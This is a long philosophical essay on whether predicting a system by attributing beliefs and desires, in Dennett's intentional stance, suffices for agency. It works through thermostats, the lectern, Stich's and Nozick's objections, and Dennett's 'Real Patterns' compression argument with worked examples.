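# The intentional stance as a criterion for agency

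## What does it mean to call something an agent?

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method and distinguished it from prediction based on a system's design or its physics. He held that a system is a believer if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. Applied to agency, his idea gives the criterion that any system we can predict in this way is an agent, with no further conditions. Critics reply that a method of prediction can work for many reasons, and that some of the systems it works for only look like agents.

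An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Most parties to the dispute would accept this definition, mainly because it leaves open what counts as acting and having a goal. A woman who crosses the street to buy bread is an agent on any account, while hardly any account would include a stone that rolls downhill. The disagreement is about the cases in between, such as bacteria, plants, thermostats and chess programs.

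### Actions and their causes

The standard philosophical account of agency starts from action. Elizabeth Anscombe, in 1957, and Donald Davidson, in 1963, explained action in terms of doing something intentionally, which they took to mean doing it for a reason. On this account, a reason consists of a goal and a view about how to reach it. Someone who flips a switch because she wants light, and believes the switch will provide it, acts for a reason. In the version of this example in the *Agency* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the light also alerts a burglar. Alerting him is unintentional, but it still counts as something she does because it derives from something she did intentionally.

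Davidson also held that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and must do so in the right way. He gives the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slackens and the man falls. His intention caused the movement, yet he did not perform the action of letting go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks it as the most serious and persistent problem for the causal theory, since its defenders must explain what "the right way" is. The case also shows how much the theory depends on what happens inside a person, since a camera might record the same fall whether the climber let go on purpose or lost his nerve.

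Later philosophers treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, but they kept the basic idea that an agent is a being whose mental states would cause suitable movements in a suitable way. Most defenders of the theory also assume that these mental states are real inner states that represent the world as being a certain way.

That standard is hard for a bacterium to meet. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a "minimal" account for such cases, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates as four conditions. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own action, have goals or norms, and steer its experience in light of them. A bacterium can meet all four without an internal representation of its goal. The 2009 account also required the system to maintain itself through a metabolism,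 which rules out present-day machines. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, leave metabolism out of their four conditions, so a thermostat, which they use as their illustration, could qualify.

### The thermostat

Picture a thermostat on a living-room wall, set to 20 °C. Its sensor gives one of two signals, "too cold" when the room is below 20 °C and "OK" otherwise, and it can do two things, turn the heating on or turn it off. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on artificial intelligence, writes out its whole decision-making as two rules:

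- too cold → heating on
- temperature OK → heating off

On a winter evening, the room cools to 19 °C and the heating comes on. When the room warms up, the heating goes off. If someone leaves the door open, the heating may run for hours without warming the room much.

Wooldridge counts the thermostat as an agent and holds that "any control system can be viewed as an agent". He defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and capable of autonomous action there to meet its design objectives. He can use the term this broadly because he reserves "intelligent agent" for systems that also respond to change in good time, take the initiative and deal with other agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook sorts agents into five kinds of increasing sophistication. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as the standard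 example of a system that only follows condition-action rules, one step below the kind that adds an internal model. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth go further and credit the thermostat with preferences, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it "arguably does not know" that it has them. They add that whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling assumption, so it makes sense to model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals for one application and to treat a dog as part of the environment for another.

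Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske both denied that a thermostat is an agent. Jonas did so in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Dretske argued that purposeful action requires thought, and that the thought has to control the behaviour. "The thinking must explain the doing," he wrote in a 1999 paper quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007). His example there is a plant that botanists describe as changing the colour of its flowers "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected that theflowers would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. He also required that a system learn its behaviour, which a thermostat doesn't do because its rules are built in at the factory.

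This disagreement is partly a difference of purpose. Engineers want a word that covers everything from thermostats to space probes because the same design questions arise for all of them, whereas Dretske wanted to know what separates an action from a mere movement. But the difference of purpose doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Poole and Mackworth speak of preferences, and Dretske thought that kind of language was unjustified for a thermostat.

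Whether a thermostat is an agent is still debated. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts, without the internal dynamics to evaluate alternatives. Most people probably share this intuition, but by itself it is evidence about how people use the word "agent". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by definition. It treats a thermostat's setpoint as a very small mandate, but classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent because the device only compares the current temperature with the setpoint and does not appraise significance.

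Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to Dennett, took a middle position. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he used the thermostat to show the bare structure of belief and desire. It "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" it can get one by closing a switch, so the switch closes, though Bennett kept both verbs in quotation marks. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he called the analogy with thinking animals real, but proposed that we may speak of beliefs and desires only where doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may escape a predator by running, hiding or climbing, and the wish to escape unites the three. The thermostat's behavior leaves much less to unite, because every episode of heating follows the same signal.

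In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) argue instead that even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. They also see similarities between this older dispute and current ones over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are agents.

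### Evidence, constitution and explanation

Someone who insists that the thermostat really is an agent, or really is not, may have any of three questions in mind.

Behavior that seems to pursue a goal is some evidence of agency, but behavior can mislead in either direction. Suppose a visitor who has never seen a thermostat notices that the room keeps drifting back to 20 °C, whatever she does with the windows. She has some reason to suspect that something in the house is pursuing a goal, but a room deep underground might stay at one temperature with no device in it. An agent's capacity can also be missed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* gives the example of poker, where the best player may still lose through bad luck, so a record of results may not reveal the player's skill.

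To ask what agency consists in is to ask what makes a system an agent, whether or not anyone has noticed. A rash is evidence of measles, but measles consists in infection with a virus, and either can occur without the other. On the standard theory, behaviour is like the rash, in that it is evidence of agency but not what agency consists in. Dennett denies that agency depends on some hidden state behind the behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, we cannot separate the question of when to ascribe mental states from the question of when to ascribe agency, and successful prediction answers both.

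A third question is what explains the behaviour. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at seven o'clock. One answer is that the thermostat "wanted" the room at 20 °C and "took" it to be colder. Another is that a strip of metal bent as it cooled and closed an electrical contact. Both answers would have allowed a good prediction at five to seven, but whether the first explains anything is a separate matter. A person could consistently hold that predictive success is excellent evidence of agency, that agency consists in something else, and that only the metal strip explains the heating. Dretske's slogan about thinking and doing connects what agency is with what explains behaviour, because for him a system is an agent only if its thoughts explain what it does.

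A sufficient condition for agency guarantees that something is an agent, while a necessary condition is one that every agent meets, though some non-agents may meet it too. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that every agent engages in activity that can go better or worse by some standard, and gives the heart as an example of a non-agent that also does this, since it can pump well or badly. Dennett's criterion offers a sufficient condition, so to refute it, a critic must find something that is predictable from the intentional stance but is not an agent. An agent too erratic for anyone to predict would show only that predictability is not necessary for agency.

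### Policy, mechanism and belief

A broken thermostat with a stuck contact would keep the heating on all the time. During a January week when the room stayed below 20 °C, it would do exactly the same thing as the working thermostat, but the two would behave differently on a warm day. A system's policy captures this difference because it specifies how the system would respond, possibly with some randomness, to any sequence of inputs, including sequences that never occur. The working thermostat's policy is its two rules, while the broken one's is simply "heating on" whatever the signal. McGregor and colleagues assume that their observer knows a system's policy, or at least has a model of it, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching the system for a week.

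The mechanism is the set of parts and processes inside a system that produce its behaviour. Different mechanisms can implement the same policy. An old thermostat may use a strip of two metals that bends with temperature, while a new one may use a chip that compares two numbers. If both follow the two rules, they will respond identically to any sequence of signals. Anyone who thinks one could be an agent and the other not must therefore appeal to something besides the policy.

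Attributing beliefs takes one more tool. The usual mathematical stand-in for a belief is a probability, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule gives the way in which such a belief should change when new information arrives:

P(cold | signal) = P(signal | cold) × P(cold) / P(signal)

The left side is the probability that the room is cold, given the signal. P(cold) is the belief held beforehand, and P(signal) is the overall chance of getting the signal, whether or not the room is cold.

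Suppose an observer credits the thermostat with a belief of 0.3 that the room is below 20 °C. Suppose also that the sensor signals "too cold" nine times out of ten in a cold room and two times out of ten in a warm one. When the signal comes, the observer can work out the new belief. The chance that the room is cold and the signal comes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that the room is warm and the signal comes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The new belief is 0.27 divided by the total, 0.41, or about 0.66. If the room has not changed and the sensor's errors are independent, a second "too cold" signal raises it to about 0.90.

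So far the attributed belief fits the policy, since the heating is on and the room is more likely cold than not. But if the third signal is "OK", Bayes' rule lowers the belief only to about 0.52. A system that heated whenever the room was more likely cold than not would keep heating, but the thermostat switches off. The observer then has to withdraw the attribution or change it, for instance by attributing to the thermostat the belief that its sensor never errs and that the room can change from one moment to the next. Given that belief, only the latest signal matters, as in the two rules. McGregor and colleagues are interested in this kind of consistency over time, in which an observer who attributes a belief now can attribute a suitably updated belief after the next input. Attributing beliefs in this way makes sense even if nothing in the metal strip corresponds to 0.66 or 0.52.

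The field is now divided among three positions on agency. Dennett holds that a system is an agent if we can reliably and extensively predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. McGregor and colleagues study as-if agency, which means behaving as a rational agent would, and leave open whether true agency requires anything more. Dretske and the defenders of the standard theory hold that an agent must have the right mechanism, so one of two systems with the same policy might be an agent while the other is not.

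## How does Dennett's intentional stance decide what is an agent?

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the method with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player wants to predict the computer's next move, and Dennett describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances. The stances rest on different assumptions, so they fail in different circumstances.

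The word "intentional" here comes from "intentionality", which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define as aboutness. It does not mean "on purpose". Unlike an iceberg, a belief about icebergs is about something. The intentional stance gets its name because it relies on states such as beliefs and desires, which are about things.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who has a copy of the program can use the design stance. She predicts the computer's reply to her move by following the program's instructions by hand. She can do this at several levels of detail, treating the smallest parts as strategy generators, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors. At every level she assumes that each part works as designed. She ignores the machine's physical condition, so her prediction may fail without warning if a component has burnt out.

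To predict a computer's reply from the physical stance, a user would need to know the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. She would trace the energy of her keystrokes through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that the number of variables would overwhelm anyone who tried it. In practice, people save the physical stance for breakdowns, which they cannot predict in any other way. Someone who says the computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in is using the physical stance.

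By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information the computer had, and expect the computer to make it. A player who takes this intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed, as in the design stance, and also that the design is optimal. By "rational" Dennett here means only optimally designed for a goal, or for a ranked set of goals such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence.

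These predictions are precarious, as Dennett says. A weakness in the program may lead to a blunder that nobody could foresee by asking what a good player would do. Some positions have no single best move. The human may also misjudge what information the computer has, for instance about her weakness for trading knights for bishops, or she may be too poor a player to find the best move. This last problem affects anyone who plays a modern chess program, who can predict with great confidence that it will win but not which moves it will make.

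One person can use all three stances on the same machine without contradicting herself. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for the machine's opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning its program and the physical stance for someone repairing it. He applied the design stance both to designed objects, such as typewriters, and to things nobody designed, such as pruned plants. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2020) splits it into an "intentional designer stance" and a "teleological design stance", and concludes that design then no longer belongs between the physical and intentional stances, where writers often place it. Little in Dennett's account of belief depends on this ordering. His account requires only that someone can predict a system from the intentional stance while knowing nothing about its program or circuits.

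### From what a system ought to believe to what it will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets the method out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

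The "ought" refers to the beliefs and desires that would be appropriate for a system of that kind in that situation, and is not moral. Dennett's more specific rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience so far has made available. A person in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no interest in it, so under this rule we don't attribute a belief about it to him. By contrast, we are very reluctant to believe a man who says he didn't know a gun was loaded after he watched someone load it.

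The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who falsely believes there is a snake on the next bar stool also truly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is close to him and that he seems to see a snake on it.

To attribute desires, the predictor starts with a basic list that includes survival, food, comfort, procreation and the absence of pain. She then adds desires for whatever the system believes are the best means to these ends. A system usually needs language to have very specific desires. Dennett's example is the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which nobody could attribute to a creature unable to ask for that meal.

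Beliefs and desires are hard to establish separately. In an example from the 1971 paper, a man stands under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett therefore assumes that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Attributing a belief or desire in any single case is still circular, but the circularity does little harm over many cases.

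The same paper includes a simple example of a prediction. A mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and a piece of cheese at another on the right. The mouse has good eyesight and an interest in both cats and food, so we attribute to it the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right. We also attribute the desires to eat the cheese and avoid the cat, which fall under more general desires to eat and avoid danger. Going right serves both desires, so we predict that the mouse will do so. We don't need to know how its brain works or whether anyone has trained it in a maze.

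To make this prediction, we must also assume that the mouse draws conclusions from its beliefs. Suppose it believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left. If it failed to put these beliefs together, it might still walk up to the cat. Dennett therefore holds that attributing beliefs is useless unless we also attribute enough rationality to act on them. He doesn't mean that the mouse contemplates truths of logic, since we can predict its behaviour equally well by crediting it with a rule that leads directly from "cat to the left" to "don't go left".

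If the mouse goes left after all, the predictor first asks whether it failed to see the cat, or was so hungry that the cheese outweighed the danger. She questions its rationality only if her predictions keep failing.

### From useful treatment to true belief

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that the definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". A sceptic could say that a chess computer has "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead, and would still make the same predictions. He also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

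By 1981 Dennett was making the much stronger claim that a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To be a true believer is to be an intentional system, which is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Such a system has a particular belief, such as that there is milk in the fridge, if the belief occurs in the best, meaning most predictive, interpretation of the system.

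Dennett presented his 1981 position as one he had argued for before, but it differs in substance from his 1971 paper. In 1971, an intentional system was one whose behavior could be predicted "at least sometimes" by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and Dennett claimed only that treating it this way was useful. By 1981, the behavior had to be predictable "reliably and voluminously", and he held that a system meeting this standard really had beliefs. He also admitted in 1981 that he had sometimes invited the reading that whether a system has beliefs depends on who is predicting its behavior, and he rejected that reading. He wrote that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. McGregor and colleagues' notion of as-if agency is closer to Dennett's 1971 position, since it also leaves open whether the system really has what the observer attributes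 to it.

A prediction can be reliable without being exact. Dennett notes that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. If there are thirty legal moves, a player who narrows them down to six has ruled out four fifths of them without knowing which one will be played. Similarly, someone who knows what a stock trader believes about the market may be confident that he won't buy utilities today, even though nobody can predict every purchase he will make.

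All of this concerns belief. To conclude that a system is an agent, we also need the premise that a system acts in pursuit of goals if it has beliefs and desires and generally does what they make reasonable. Dennett's procedure makes this premise look natural but doesn't establish it. The procedure starts by treating the object as a rational agent and ends by predicting what it will do to further its goals, and treating something as an agent in order to predict it doesn't show that it is one. *True Believers* defends the claim that the beliefs are genuine, but someone who accepts that claim could still deny that the behaviour amounts to action.

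Davidson's climber, whose hand slackened from nerves, gives such a person some support. An observer could have correctly predicted the fall from the climber's belief and desire, although he did not let go on purpose. So the premise is false for single movements, but it is more plausible for a whole system over a long period. The climber's nerves happened to produce the movement that suited his desire, but they would not have helped him untie a knot. If a system's behaviour suits its beliefs and desires on thousands of different occasions, luck of that kind can hardly explain all of it, though a critic may still want to know what does.

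### The lectern, lightning and the thermostat

In the 1981 paper Dennett applies the strategy to many things besides people. We set better traps for animals by considering what they know and want. A clam that "believes" there is danger nearby will keep its shell closed until something convinces it otherwise. He advises gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by making another path more obvious to the lightning.

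Dennett concedes that this list mixes serious attributions with useful metaphors and "outright frauds". But he declines to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they did, because he thinks the task would be endless or would end in an arbitrary decision. His criterion would therefore be empty unless it excluded some things by itself.

Dennett uses the example of a lectern to show that successfully predicting a thing's behaviour from beliefs and desires isn't enough to make it an intentional system. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this made the lectern an intentional system, anything would be one. Dennett excludes it because the intentional stance gives us no power to predict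 the lectern that we didn't already have. We knew it would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

Pushing the lectern into the corridor shows how little the attribution helped to predict its behaviour. An agent that wanted to be at the centre of civilisation would try to return, but the lectern stays in the corridor. The predictor then has to invent a new desire, or a new belief about where the centre is. If someone swaps the mouse's cat and cheese, she only has to update what the mouse can see. She leaves its desires unchanged and predicts that it will go left.

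The 1981 answer has a weakness, because how much predictive power we gain by attributing beliefs to something depends on what we could already predict. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it, and a physicist with unlimited powers of calculation would gain nothing by attributing them to us. Dennett replies that even such a physicist would miss real patterns in our behaviour by ignoring our beliefs and desires.

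In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) returned to the lectern example to answer the philosopher Mark Richard, who had argued that Dennett could not say what a belief is if he could not say what isn't one. Dennett replied that a single successful prediction, such as that the lectern will do nothing, doesn't count for much. The test is whether the assumption of rationality lets us generate as many new predictions as we like, on the spot, and whether the vast majority of them turn out to be far better than chance. He explained that this was why he had written "voluminously". Lightning probably fails this test too, since the electrician's story yields predictions about paths to ground and little else. But Dennett doesn't say how many predictions a system must support to qualify, so the standard separates clear cases better than close ones.

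The thermostat is the closest of these cases. In 1981 Dennett called it about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. "Going along with the gag", he allowed it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. He then withdrew most of this, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it can believe that some A is too F, and that to make A more F it should do K. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is a belief about a boiler only because someone has connected it to one.

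Dennett then imagines adding to the thermostat piece by piece. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

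Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else. The plain thermostat could control a train without any change to its internal organisation, but a device that looks for shivering people and buys fuel could not. With each addition, fewer interpretations of A, F and K fit the whole system, until only one is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. Dennett holds that we then say the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. The additions also require far more complicated internal machinery, so he thinks a criterion based on prediction still severely constrains how a genuine believer can work.

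Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a mere device turns into a believer. A plain thermostat already has a very undemanding representation of the world, fancier thermostats have more demanding ones, and human beings are much further along the same scale. If agency follows belief, it too comes in degrees, and the plain thermostat has almost none.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that this is a matter of degree but points out that some things can still fail to qualify at all. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Everything it does is a single movement in response to a single stimulus, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Bennett's test is that such descriptions must unite otherwise unconnected episodes. Dennett could adopt this test with little change to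 his own view, since it requires the same variety of behaviour that he adds to the thermostat step by step.

### Are people rational enough?

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), raises a different objection, arguing that human beings, the best examples of believers, are not rational enough for the method. An ideally rational system never holds contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from what it believes, but people fall short of this all the time. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the onboard computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both are ordinary explanations in terms of belief, but neither makes sense for an ideally rational system. Desires can be irrational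 too, as when a man knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives and still wants the bar at the checkout.

Dennett had written in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of the person's information or goals. If the failures keep coming, we may have to abandon the intentional stance for the design stance, as he thought we sometimes do with the insane. Stich replies that people don't treat familiar mistakes this way. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Stich adds that Dennett's notion of belief would make nonsense of the psychology of reasoning, which describes people's mistakes in terms of what they believe. Stich (1985) later argued against the broader claim that no experiment could show people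 to be irrational.

Dennett also argued that natural selection keeps people close to the ideal, because creatures with mostly false beliefs would not survive. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then treats all similar food as poisonous may hold many false beliefs and live longer because of them.

Dennett replied that the method never required perfect rationality. In *True Believers*, the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". The system need only be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter for what it is doing now. In another paper from 1981, which Stich quotes, Dennett grants that we also use what we have learned from experience about how people think, but insists that this knowledge is "laid over" a framework of rational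 norms. He also accepts that in cases of self-deception or contradictory belief, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes.

Dennett resisted building the mistakes into the definition of belief. Suppose a population of poor chess players makes, on average, three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would conclude that they play chess badly, not that they play a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. Dennett argued that people who miss the consequences of their beliefs are likewise falling short of the norms of belief rather than following looser ones.

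This mostly succeeds as a defence of the criterion, because a system can be reliably predictable without being perfectly so. The boy at the lemonade stand may get the change wrong, but he still pours the lemonade, takes the money and tries to give some back. However, the assumption of rationality stops a predictor from choosing beliefs and desires to fit whatever happens, as she could with the lectern, and if she may also add any mistake she likes, she can again fit any behaviour. The mistakes she attributes, like the beliefs, must therefore help her make new predictions. "Not yet very good at sums" does this, because she can also use it to predict that he may give her the wrong change tomorrow.

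Stich would rather drop the ideal of rationality altogether. He argues that we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with ourselves, so we can describe people who make the kinds of mistakes we make, but not minds very unlike ours. This may well be right about everyday practice, but it is less suitable as a general test of agency. Dennett had argued in 1971 that we could predict creatures on a distant planet, however unlike us, if natural selection had adapted them to their surroundings. If those creatures reasoned very differently from us, Stich's account would make it hard to say what they believed, however well we could predict them.

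Stich's deeper doubt is about the "ought" in Dennett's procedure. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. On each answer, we would predict that the frog will flick its tongue. Dennett can reply that any of them is enough to establish that the frog is an intentional system. His method would then be better at showing that the frog has beliefs than at showing what it believes.

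## Does agency depend on who is looking?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to Dennett. Suppose Martians arrive who understand people as well as a clever engineer understands a thermostat. They can calculate what every particle on Wall Street will do, so they can predict days in advance the ink marks that will report the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of a broker as wanting anything. If a system is a believer because attributing beliefs to it helps us predict it, then people seem to be believers for one another but not for the Martians. Whether something is an agent would then depend on who is predicting it.

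### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replies in *True Believers* that the Martians could predict everything and still miss a real pattern. They might foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss the pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares this to understanding an engine, which he says requires realising that various devices could fit the spark plug's socket and do the same job.

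He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate far more to reach it, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

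A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could include the human predictor in its calculations, and then nothing she said would surprise it. Dennett agreed, but answered that the Martian would still be baffled that this piece of mechanism could produce a true sentence about the car from so little information.

The reply proves less than it seems to, because the Martian can also calculate what would have happened in other circumstances. It could calculate that the effect on the market would be the same if the broker dialled with his other hand, or if a colleague placed the order for him. With enough such calculations, it would find the pattern from physics alone. This partly helps Dennett, since a pattern that can be found without any interest in beliefs does not depend only on the observer. But the Martian has found only a class of movements with the same effect.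 Someone could accept that the class is real and still deny that the movements have a belief and a desire in common.

Dennett adds that the Martians would still need the intentional stance. Anyone who enters a prediction contest must think of themselves as wanting to win, and of their opponent as having made a prediction. This shows that the Martians would have the concept of a believer, but not that they would be wrong not to apply it to us.

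### When a pattern saves bits

Dennett's reply depends on what makes a pattern real. Ten years later, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) bases the answer on the theory of data compression. It starts with six images (A to F), each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white along each row to make five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also added random noise, more to some images than to others. The squares are almost perfect in image D, but in F the noise has wiped them out so that readers can't tell they were ever there.

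One way to describe one of these images to someone who can't see it is to go through it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This full transcription, or bit map, works for any image, including pure noise. Image D can be described in a shorter message that states the bar-code rule and lists the dots that break it. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts data as random if no description of them is shorter than the bit map. He says they contain a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

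Stating the rule shortens the message only if there are few enough exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and the number of exceptions takes another 10. Each exception's position among the 900 dots also takes 10 bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 positions and ten can distinguish 1,024. With k exceptions, the message is 60 + 10k bits long, so it is shorter than the 900-bit bit map only if k is below 84, or about 9% of the dots.

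By this measure there is no bar code in images A and C, which Dennett describes as bar code with 25% noise, although anyone can see it. The measure fails here because listing the exceptions one by one takes more bits than necessary. If 225 dots are wrong, the sender could instead number every possible set of 225 dots and send the number of the set that matches, which takes about 725 bits instead of 2,250.

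| Wrong dots | Rule plus a list of positions | Rule plus the number of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | about 130 bits |
| 84 (9%) | 900 bits | about 460 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | about 785 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | about 955 bits |

With the better code, the rule saves bits until about 320 dots are wrong, a little over a third of the image. When half are wrong, as we would expect from pure noise, stating the rule only makes the message longer. One observer might therefore miss a saving that another finds, but whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on either observer.

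No general method can compute the length of the shortest possible description, so comparing real models requires a substitute. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses total description length, which is the length of a model plus the length of the corrections it needs. His example is the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 bits if each correction takes one. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16. The second model is the best of the three, but the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, so a model he doesn't list would need only 8 bits. An observer can easily find a real pattern and miss a better one.

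### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett moves from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, will be on if exactly three are, and will be off otherwise. There is no other physics and nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule carefully can predict every later state without error. This puts her in the same position as Nozick's Martians.

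People who watch the game soon start talking about patterns instead of cells. One such pattern, the glider, is an arrangement of five cells that reappears every four ticks one square further along the diagonal. An observer can predict that it will be 100 squares further along after 400 ticks without working out the states in between. Her prediction is riskier than the physicist's because debris may break up the glider.

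Someone could in principle build a computer out of such parts. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10 trillion cells. If each cell were one millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. The computer could play chess, and an observer who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do. Without considering the computer as a chess player, she would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

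This is a better answer to Nozick than the stockbroker example, because everyone can agree that the physics is complete and that the chess is there too. But nobody can restore 10 trillion cells from "rook takes queen", whereas a receiver can restore every dot in the images from the bar-code rule and its exceptions. An observer who wanted the state of every cell would do better with Conway's rule, so the intentional description is shorter only for one who is content to know the next move. Dennett accepts that we often want an inexact copy that keeps the pattern we care about, so the observer's interests matter when she decides what to predict. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) makes the related argument that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's reading of simple, high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour.

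### Two observers, two patterns

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Suppose they both bet one pound at even odds. If Jones is wrong a quarter of the time, he gains 50p per bet on average, and if Brown is wrong one time in twenty, he gains 90p. Jones still earns more overall if he can place two bets in the time Brown takes to place one. Neither is making a mistake, and neither could keep winning if his pattern were an illusion.

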